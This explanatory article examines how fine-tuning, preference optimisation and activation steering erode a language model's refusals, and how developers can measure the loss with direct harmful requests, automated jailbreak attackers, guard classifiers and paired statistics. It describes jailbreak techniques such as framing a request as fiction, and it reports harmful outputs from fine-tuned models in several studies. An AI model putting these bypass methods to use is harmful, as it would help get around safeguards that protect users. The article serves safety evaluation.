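# How Customising a Language Model Weakens Its Safety Training: Fine-Tuning, Preference Optimisation and Activation Steering Compared

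## Safety training and three ways to customise a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A few companies train such models at great expense, train them further to decline harmful requests, and then release them. Other developers customise the released models for their own purposes. A bank may want answers in its house tone, and a software firm may want output that its other programs can read. Customising a model means changing its weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs). Researchers found in 2023 that even harmless customisation can weaken a model's refusals, so the bank's assistant may be easier to talk into harmful answers than the original model.

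### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the opening words of an answer strongly influence the rest. An answer that begins "Sure, here are the steps" will usually give the steps, and one that begins "I'm sorry, but" will usually decline.

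Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) that passes through the stack. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The weights determine what each layer computes and stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model computes the residual stream afresh for each prompt. A developer who wants different behaviour can therefore change the weights once, or leave them alone and change the residual stream on every run.

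### What safety training adds

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue nearly anything, including a request for help with a crime. Companies therefore train it further to make it a useful assistant. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably. It uses much the same methods that customers later use for their own purposes. The model imitates example answers, some of them refusals, and learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of learning from such judgements, the company first trains a separate reward model on people's preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, *From Weights to Activations*, 2026).

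A model produces a refusal in the same way as any other answer. Safety training makes words like "I can't help with that" very probable after a harmful request, and a helpful opening improbable. Some services also place filters around the model to catch bad requests or answers, but the refusal itself comes from the same weights as the model's other answers, so a change made to the model for an unrelated reason can affect it.

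Safety-trained models make two kinds of mistake. They sometimes refuse harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. This annoys customers and gives developers a reason to customise. They also sometimes answer harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Externalities* that safety-trained models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, including those that automated programs find by repeatedly rewording a request.

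### Three routes to a customised model

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write better instructions in the prompt, which changes neither the weights nor how the model computes its activations. Google Cloud advises customers to try this first and move on to training if the results aren't good enough. Training can give more consistent results, and it saves money when every request would otherwise need a long set of instructions.

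In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives sample data for an accurate but sarcastic chatbot, which, for instance, attributes the Mona Lisa to an obscure artist called Leonardo da Vinci. Microsoft's service accepts as few as ten examples, though Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good ones and recommends hundreds or thousands for a successful result. According to Google Cloud, SFT is also typically used to produce strict output formats, sort documents into categories and match the style of a particular field. Data sets for these purposes need not contain any harmful requests.

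Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For example, a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. LoRA might pair it with two thin matrices, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together hold 64,000 numbers. Multiplying the thin matrices gives a correction of the same shape as the original matrix, and the model adds this correction to the original. A developer who keeps the added matrices separate can later remove them to restore the original model. LoRA works for both preference optimisation and SFT.

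Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Training changes the weights so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives the example of a question about how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives the day's high and low temperatures, while the other says only that it is not particularly cold. Neither answer is harmful, and the developer simply prefers more detail. OpenAI suggests the method for chat messages with the right tone and for summaries that focus on the right things. The best-known variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model during training with a reference copy. Another, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines the comparison of answers with imitation of the preferred one. Both OpenAI and Google Cloud's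 *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommend a round of SFT on the preferred answers before preference optimisation. A finished model may therefore carry the effects of both, which makes it harder to tell which one caused any damage to its safety training.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its weights unchanged. The developer picks a behaviour, finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and adds a vector in that direction to the residual stream. In a simple example from the engineer Sean Goedecke, the developer makes a model terse by running a hundred prompts through it twice, the second time with the words "respond tersely" attached, and subtracting one set of activations from the other to get the steering vector. The developer therefore supplies a set of contrasting prompts and chooses which layer to steer and how strongly.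 The technique relies on the idea that models represent many concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, approximately as directions in activation space. Harmless uses include shorter answers and a consistent brand voice, both of which appear in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Xiong and colleagues study two others: output in JSON, a data format that other programs can read, and fewer refusals of innocent questions.

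Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as a "local and reversible" way to change behaviour. It is reversible because a developer can restore the original model at once by setting the steering strength to zero. But it may not be local. Refusal has a direction in activation space, and a vector meant to change only the format of an answer may also shift the model's activations along that direction.

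### What hosted services offer in late 2026

A developer can customise a model through a hosted service, which keeps the weights on its own machines and accepts training data from customers, or use a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Hosted services offer SFT and preference optimisation, but the closed models available for customisation are becoming fewer.

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Models already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 means 14 January 2027. As of May 2026, Microsoft still listed SFT and DPO for those two models on its cloud service. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*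 listed only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Google's customers can apply SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to Gemini models, the last of which has the developer supply a way of scoring answers rather than example answers.

The selection of open-weight models is wider. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes a dozen added in March 2026, including gpt-oss-120b and several sizes of Qwen, which customers can train with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Fireworks AI offers SFT, DPO and ORPO for model families such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama, although not every model supports every method, according to its *Managed Training Overview*. The managed version of the service trains only LoRA matrices. Some companies now treat customisation as their main business. Thinking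 Machines released an open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026 and made it available for fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

None of these lists of training methods includes steering. Goedecke points out that people who use a model through an API (an interface that takes prompts and returns answers) cannot access the weights or activations that steering requires. Goodfire deprecated its hosted steering service in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Steering* lets users upload their own vectors and try them on open models such as Gemma, but its limit of 240 requests an hour makes it better suited to research than to a busy product.

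In practice, a developer who wants to steer a product needs open weights and control of the software that runs them. Even with both, a developer using vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users at once, cannot alter activations by default. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that makes this possible. The developer lists the vector, the layers and the strength in a configuration file, and can override these settings for individual requests. The product's steering, and possibly its safety, could therefore vary from one request to the next.

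Where a model is hosted also affects who checks it. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. It still tells customers to run their own evaluations. A developer who downloads open weights and changes them on their own hardware has no provider to test the model or block its deployment, so any testing is up to them.

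### The safety margin

A model can become less safe while still giving the same answers to every question its developer thinks to ask. A model's safety margin is how much more pressure it can take before it answers a harmful request that it now refuses. Pressure here means anything a user can do with words, such as rephrasing the request, placing it in a story or persisting.

Suppose a chain of shops customises a model to chat with customers in a brisk, friendly style. A tester asks the original and customised models how to shoplift, and both refuse. The tester then asks both for a short story in which an old thief teaches a beginner to shoplift, step by step. The original writes the story but leaves out any usable method, while the customised model includes the whole method in the dialogue. Customisation weakened the model's safety training enough for the disguised request to work, but not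 the direct one, so a test that used only the direct question would miss the difference.

This can happen because refusal is probabilistic. If the original model opens with a refusal 99.9 per cent of the time when it gets the blunt question, and the customised one 97 per cent of the time, someone who asks each model once will most likely see two refusals. But the customised model starts closer to answering, so disguising the question might make it answer even if the same disguise barely affects the original. Xiong and colleagues test for this by giving a model harmful requests first exactly as a standard test set words them, and then through programs that keep rewriting each request based on the model's replies.

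Testers have to measure the margin indirectly, by pressuring a model until it stops refusing, and the result depends on the kind of pressure they choose. A model might still refuse a request framed as fiction but comply when the user claims to be a doctor.

### Who means harm

Customisation can weaken safety in three situations. In one, the developer means harm and removes the safeguards on purpose. Xiong and colleagues observe that most earlier research on steering and safety took this attacker's point of view or used steering as a diagnostic tool.

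In another, the developer customises a model with innocent data for an innocent purpose and releases it to the public, where some users may be hostile. A hostile user cannot see or alter the customisation, and can only send prompts and read the answers. Xiong and colleagues design their experiments around this situation, keeping the steering fixed and letting the simulated attacker change only the prompt. A fine-tuned model behind a company's chat window is in the same situation.

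Developers can also weaken a model's safety while trying to improve it. Xiong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Razin and others, who found that DPO can make a model less safe even when it is used to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests.

Accidental damage includes cases where an innocent developer has hostile users and cases where an effort to improve safety backfires. These developers would have good reason to test for the damage and repair it, unlike a developer who removed the safeguards deliberately. The distinction between accident and intent is slightly less clear when a developer wants to reduce over-refusal. That developer intends to suppress refusals only of harmless requests, but the same change can also suppress refusals of harmful ones.

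## Measuring safety before and after a change

A developer who wants to know whether customisation has weakened a model's safety needs to test it both before and after the change, because models differ widely in how often they give unsafe answers to begin with. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, put the same 1,840 unsafe questions to four open models before fine-tuning them. An automatic classifier flagged 5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as unsafe, and 27 per cent of Qwen-3-4B's. If the classifier flagged 10 per cent after customisation, the Llama model would have become less safe but the Qwen model safer.

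The developer should change only one thing between the two tests, but this can be difficult. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, give the example of fine-tuning a model on two data sets of different sizes, with the same number of passes through each. The larger set produces more training steps, so a difference in safety between the resulting models could come from the content of the data or the amount of training.

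The second test should use the exact configuration that customers will get, including any standing instructions, the randomness setting and any compression of the weights. Compression can affect safety by itself. When Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, loaded an unmodified model in a memory-saving 4-bit format, the share of its English answers that a classifier flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points in a single run. A developer who tested only the full-precision model would miss such a change. Developers should also test a steered model at every steering strength the product will use.

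The tests before and after the change should use the same prompts. Models are much more likely to comply with some harmful requests than others, so a new set of prompts could change the score even if the model stayed the same.

### What to count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines. Each measure can mislead when used alone.

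A low ASR may mean only that the model has become useless. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model refusing every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark. ASR also depends on whether the test requests are harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that one of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts in a published set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that question is harmless, but the benchmark counts the answer as a successful attack.

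The refusal rate has the opposite problem, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for political insults to use on a relative at dinner. The model replied with a vague sentence about the economy being a disaster, which the benchmark's classifier counted as compliance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared a classifier that detects compliance with one that detects harm, and generally found more compliance than harm. For the smallest model, the two rates sometimes moved in opposite directions during training.

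A fall in over-refusal looks like an improvement, but it also happens when a model becomes more willing to answer everything, harmful requests included.

### Direct requests and automated attackers

Most safety benchmarks consist of direct requests, which ask for something harmful in plain words. These benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, but they can miss a loss of safety margin, as in the shoplifting example. A rise in ASR on direct requests shows that the margin has already run out for some of them, but it does not show how close the model is to answering the rest.

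An automated attacker can measure the margin. It uses a second language model to reword each request until the target gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. Suppose an original model and its customised version both refuse 100 direct requests. If, within 20 attempts per request, the attacker gets harmful answers to 10 of them from the original and 35 from the customised version, customisation has reduced the margin. The attacker should start afresh on each model, because wording that works on the original may not work best on the customised version.

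The limit on attempts must be the same for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a model that gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of giving at least one in 392 attempts. They also asked Llama 2 7B each of the 160 prompts 50 times, without rewording them, at a high setting for randomness. The model gave at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the prompts. An earlier study that asked once per prompt had reported 31 per cent for the same model.

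### Errors by the guard

Few developers can afford to have people read thousands of answers, so developers usually use an automatic classifier, called a guard or a judge, to label a model's answers as safe or unsafe. The classifier is often a language model itself.

Guards are least reliable on the answers that automated attackers produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four guards against human labels on answers from direct requests and several kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the guards did only slightly better on average than guessing. Another guard had already flagged every answer in the set, so the test left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify and does not show that guards are useless in general. But the flagged answers determine the ASR. An attack that makes thousands of attempts also gives the guard thousands of chances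 to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

A guard that makes the same errors before and after customisation would at least give the direction of a change correctly. The trouble is that customisation changes how a model writes, and this can change the guard's error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the result:

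flagged rate = (true rate × detection rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of harmful answers that the guard flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and the guard detects 90 per cent of them each time. If its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent for the original model and 7 per cent for the fine-tuned one, the flagged rate rises from 6.4 to 11.2 per cent. The rise comes entirely from false alarms, but it makes the fine-tuned model look much less safe.

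A developer who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents the standard correction, which in the same terms is:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The developer has to estimate the error rates from human-labelled answers from both models. In the example, correcting the fine-tuned model's result with the false-alarm rate measured on its own answers gives the right figure, 5 per cent. Using the original model's rate gives 10.4 per cent, barely better than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when a language model marked two other models' answers to biology questions. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better.

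The guard's instructions also need to stay fixed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a guard's policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1 per cent of its verdicts, beyond the variation expected from running it twice.

### A harmless fine-tune in four languages

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested how much of a measured change in safety is real. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They trained it three times with LoRA, each time with a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Before evaluating the second and third models, they wrote down their main predictions, including that flagged answers would rise more in Korean than in English.

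The test used 291 direct harmful requests in each training language and in Swahili, which was not in the training data. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, labelled the answers to these requests and to about 250 harmless prompts per language that were written to look unsafe. The table gives the original model's rates and the average change after fine-tuning, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

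| Language | Flagged answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmful requests | Flagged answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% (+0.9) | 71.1% (−5.3*) | 1.6% (+3.7*) |
| Korean | 5.2% (+12.7*) | 59.8% (−10.3*) | 5.6% (+5.5*) |
| Chinese | 8.6% (+4.4*) | 66.3% (−8.1*) | 4.8% (+7.5*) |
| Swahili | 6.2% (+0.3) | 50.9% (−9.3*) | 10.4% (+2.5) |

The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged more than tripled, from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent. It rose to at least 15.5 per cent with every seed, and by about as much when the researchers left Korean out of the training data. In English they detected no change, although the interval of −1.8 to +3.8 points leaves room for a small rise. Benign fine-tuning has affected languages unevenly in other models too. A developer who tested ASR only in English would probably have released this model. Over-refusal in English would have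 been even more misleading, since it fell from 9.6 per cent to between 6.0 and 7.2 per cent, depending on the seed.

People then read some of the Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. The first reader, one of the researchers, did not detect a rise in unsafe answers. On 145 prompts, this reader marked 5 of the original model's answers and 11 of the fine-tuned model's as unsafe, while the guard flagged 6 and 18. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team did detect a rise. They read answers from one seed, for which the guard had measured a rise of 14.1 points. Their marks gave rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40 to 75 per cent of the guard's figure.

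All of the human evidence comes from one seed, and the researchers treat the outside readings as exploratory. Readers might also mark fine-tuned answers more harshly because of their style. However, when two of them read answers to 40 English prompts, both marked slightly fewer of the fine-tuned model's answers as unsafe, which suggests that style was not making them harsher. It seems safe to conclude that the Korean rise is real and that the guard exaggerated it.

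The readings also indicate why. Among the answers that the first reader marked as safe in the same round, the guard flagged 3 of 148 from the original model and 9 of 135 from the fine-tuned one. If that reader was right, the guard's false-alarm rate rose from about 2 to about 7 per cent. These counts include some answers to prompts outside the 145, which are only the prompts for which the first reader reached a verdict on both models' answers.

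The results are less clear for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 19.2 to 40.3 per cent, but two readers detected a rise and two did not. Nikkumbh and colleagues consider a rise on Granite likely but not established.

### Subtracting the change on harmless prompts

The harmless prompts give another estimate of how much the guard overstated the rise. After fine-tuning, the guard flagged 11.1 per cent of the Korean answers to these prompts, up from 5.6 per cent, a rise of 5.5 points. If this happened only because the guard reacted differently to the model's writing, and the effect was the same for answers to harmful requests, then it also caused 5.5 points of the 12.7-point rise there. That leaves a rise of 7.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 12.4), which is 57 per cent of the guard's figure and within the range that the human readers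 gave.

The subtraction depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that all the extra flags on harmless prompts are false alarms. Nobody has read those answers, and a model that refuses less may sometimes give a harmful answer to an innocent question about a dangerous subject. In that case, the subtraction removes some real harm from the measurement.

It also assumes that extra false alarms are equally common on both kinds of prompt. They could be rarer on harmful requests, because many of the answers are plain refusals, which are easy to classify, or more common, because the other answers discuss dangerous subjects. Finally, it assumes that the guard misses the same share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning.

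Applying the same subtraction to the other training languages shows that it is unreliable. It gives −2.8 points in English and −3.1 in Chinese, which would mean that fine-tuning made the model safer, even though it refused fewer harmful requests in both languages. The figure of 7.2 is a useful rough check on the Korean result, particularly since it agrees with the readers, but a developer shouldn't treat it as a corrected measurement.

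### Measuring a model worth deploying

The fine-tuned Tiny Aya also became worse at its own task. Its average score for following instructions fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale of 1 to 7. A developer wouldn't want to release such a model, and its loss of safety might just be part of a general decline.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should avoid this by first deciding what the model should do well, then picking the training settings that achieve it, and then measuring the safety of the resulting model. They trained four models on five data sets with several LoRA settings, and tested each model after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Harmful answers generally became more common in the first epoch or two and then less common. Accuracy on the task was usually highest after the last epoch, so a safety test after the first would have measured a model that no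 developer would choose.

Fraser and colleagues instead found that harmfulness stayed level or rose as training continued. Part of the disagreement may be because they counted compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a guard model classified as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both on a small Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose.

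Testing capability also shows when safety scores are unreliable. Two of the data sets taught the models to reply with a single letter or with "true" or "false", and some of the models then answered everything this way. One replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. A person would call this reply useless but safe. Llama Guard 3, the guard model, labelled many such replies unsafe, probably because they were unlike the answers in its training data. For Qwen-3-4B trained on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version had a harmfulness rate of 49 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the original. Much of that increase may come from the guard mislabelling single-letter replies.

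Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, and it tends to be high for incoherent writing. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the product's format. For example, a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions could be tested with harmful multiple-choice questions.

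A follow-up by Nikkumbh and colleagues comes closer to this standard. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya to summarise news articles in one sentence, and its summaries improved on a standard measure of overlap with human ones. The share of flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points, but this time the guard flagged no more answers to harmless Korean prompts than before. The rise is smaller than in the main experiment, but there is less reason to attribute it to the guard or to a failed fine-tune. However, the model also got worse at following general instructions.

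### How much results vary between runs

A careful comparison can give a different result when it is repeated. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets. They repeated each training run with five seeds, saved the model after each of five epochs, and tested the saved models on 440 unsafe requests.

Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed, which developers usually leave to chance. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings fulfilled 73 per cent of the 440 requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

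Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model several times, because of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely token. At 0.7, a more typical setting, one fine-tuned model responded to a request for abuse of Asian students by scolding the user in one run and writing xenophobic insults in another. Fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 also made the Llama models more harmful on average, but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

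How a developer should test a model's safety depends on the purpose of the test. Finding out whether a training method is safe requires training with several random seeds, because a single run may give a good result by chance. A developer about to release a particular model needs to test that model several times, at the temperatures users can choose. A good result for that model does not show that a version retrained on the same data will also be safe.

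### A minimum test set

The following set of tests would catch most of the problems described so far. The developer runs every test on both the original and the customised model, with the same guard, guard instructions and limits on answer length.

- About 300 direct harmful requests in every language the product will serve, including languages absent from the training data.
- As many of those requests as the budget allows through an automated attacker, with the same number of attempts for each model.
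- About 250 harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about killing weeds. The developer counts refusals, which give over-refusal, and also the answers that the guard flags.
- Examples of the product's own task that were not in the training data, with a score for quality and a check that the model still writes coherently when asked about other things.
- A sample of answers in each language for a native speaker to read without knowing which model wrote them.
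- A second run of the original model, to show how much the scores move when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar comparison between two samples from the same model.

A limit on answer length can distort the comparison, so its effect should be checked separately. Nikkumbh and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, which affected 34 per cent of the original model's Korean answers but only 8 per cent of the fine-tuned model's in one run. The original might have seemed safer because its answers stopped early. When they regenerated the cut-off answers with a higher limit, the rise in unsafe Korean answers after fine-tuning stayed about the same.

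Human reading is more efficient when it concentrates on the prompts where the guard's verdict changed. Two of the Korean readers saw all 53 such prompts and 97 of the other 238. An estimate for the full set therefore counts each of the 97 as about two and a half prompts.

### Statistics for paired prompts

Because both models answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which one model behaves safely and the other harmfully, since the others show no change. Suppose that out of 291 prompts, 12 get a harmful answer only from the customised model and 3 only from the original. ASR has then risen by 3.1 percentage points, a net increase of 9 prompts. If customisation had no effect, each of these 15 prompts would be equally likely to get its harmful answer from either model. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12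 to 3 would then be 3.5 per cent, which is below the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

Pairing makes a test considerably more sensitive. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that for 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, a paired test typically needed less than half as many prompts as a standard formula for unpaired ones. The smallest change that a paired test can reliably detect is approximately:

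smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of prompts)

Here the difference for each prompt is 1, 0 or −1, and "reliably" means with 80 per cent probability. If the two models differ on a tenth of the prompts, 291 prompts are enough to detect a change of about 5 points. Detecting a change of 3 points would take around 860 prompts. A small test that finds no significant change may therefore have missed a real one, so developers should report the confidence interval as well as whether the change was significant.

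McNemar's test needs a single yes or no from each model for each prompt. If repeated runs or different seeds produce several answers per prompt, the developer can average their scores and use a bootstrap. The developer draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and calculates the change in ASR. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling several answers to each question to reduce noise, and reporting the difference between two models with its own standard error.

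Translations and rewordings of one request are not independent, because a model that answers one version is more likely to answer the others. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole requests, each with all its versions. Treating 100 requests in five wordings as 500 separate tests would make the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

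A bootstrap over prompts also leaves out the variation between training runs, so a report should give the result for each seed as well as the average. A developer who checks three measures in four languages makes 12 comparisons. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one p-value fell below the 5 per cent threshold. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.4 per cent. The developer can also choose one or two main comparisons before looking at the results, and use the others only to suggest further tests.

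## Supervised fine-tuning on harmless data

Studies differ on how much supervised fine-tuning on harmless data reduces a model's safety and how much of that reduction a careful developer can avoid.

### The training loss

During SFT, a program adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a sum over all the examples:

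loss = − Σ log p(answer | instructions, request; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights, Δθ is the change that training makes to them, and p is the probability that the changed model gives to the example answer, given the user's request and any standing instructions. Because the model writes one token at a time, the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A token with a probability of 90 per cent adds only 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6. The tokens that the original model was unlikely to write therefore have the most influence on training.

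Suppose a chain of shops trains a model on 1,000 exchanges in which an assistant cheerfully answers customers' questions. The training does not aim to remove refusals, but none of the exchanges contains a harmful request, so the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses such requests.

Training on each example also makes its opening words, such as "Sure thing", more likely. The original model almost never refuses a question about opening hours, so the training has few refusals to suppress there. But the same weights produce the opening words after a harmful request. Making "Sure thing" more likely after a question about opening hours may therefore make it more likely after a question about shoplifting, since no example teaches the model to treat the two differently.

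Even a modest shift could remove much of the safety margin. In the earlier example, refusals of a blunt request fell from 99.9 to 97 per cent, which multiplied the odds of an answer (initially 1 to 999) by about 30. Suppose the original model refuses a disguised version of the request 80 per cent of the time, so the odds of an answer are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 30 would make the model answer 88 per cent of the time. Real training does not shift every request equally, but the arithmetic shows why refusals of requests near the boundary are the first to fail.

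Qi and colleagues suggest two broader explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a new task loses some of what it learned from earlier ones. The other is that safety training balances helpfulness against harmlessness, and examples that reward only helpfulness may upset that balance.

### The 2023 finding

Qi and colleagues published their paper in October 2023, soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Companies had worked hard to make their models refuse harmful prompts, but that work did not necessarily cover models that customers later fine-tuned. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta.

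The researchers used harmless data sets that were already popular with developers. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct is for training models to discuss images, so the researchers attached an image encoder to Llama before training on this data. They trained for one pass through each data set and followed the officially recommended settings for Llama.

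They then tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. They set the temperature to zero and gave the original and fine-tuned models the same system prompt. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that received the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
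|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Safety fell in all five comparisons. Deliberate attacks in the same paper reduced it far more, but the developers in these five cases would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose developer trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions.

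After fine-tuning, requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than other kinds, perhaps because the original safety training covered them less well. Training for longer did not necessarily make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues think this is because models that overfit the training data also get worse at writing harmful answers.

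Later studies have often found the same effect in newer models. In *SafeTune* (2026), 15 of 16 models refused less, on average across seven benchmarks, after fine-tuning on harmless data. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained open chat models on data closer to what a real product would use, 5,000 pairs of customer-support messages from a booking service. Their average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6 per cent to single digits.

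However, fine-tuning does not always make a model more harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models separately on school mathematics problems and on science questions with reasoned answers, then selected the most accurate version for each combination of model and data. Harmful answers became more common in four of the eight combinations, by less than 2 percentage points each time, and less common in the other four. For Qwen-3-4B trained on mathematics, the rate fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent.

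Some of this disagreement may arise because some studies count refusals and others count harmful answers. Results also depend on the test requests. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one published set of requests and more on another. Qwen-3-4B also had more room to improve because it started with a high rate of harmful answers.

### Medical and legal models

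Researchers made most of these models for their experiments, but *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) audits 100 models that include widely deployed medical and legal ones. It compares fine-tuned models with their bases on general safety benchmarks and field-specific benchmarks.

Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and models often improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. A developer who ran only one benchmark could therefore honestly report an improvement in a model that had become less safe in other respects. Khan and colleagues criticise the common practice in AI governance of assessing the base model and assuming that the result still holds for versions fine-tuned from it. They argue that fine-tuned models need to be tested again, in conditions like those of their intended use.

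Other comparisons of medical models with their base models also give mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for a robot health attendant and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their bases, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The UltraMedical result suggests that medical training need not make a model less safe, but training a model to do well on clinical questions evidently does not ensure that it stays safe.

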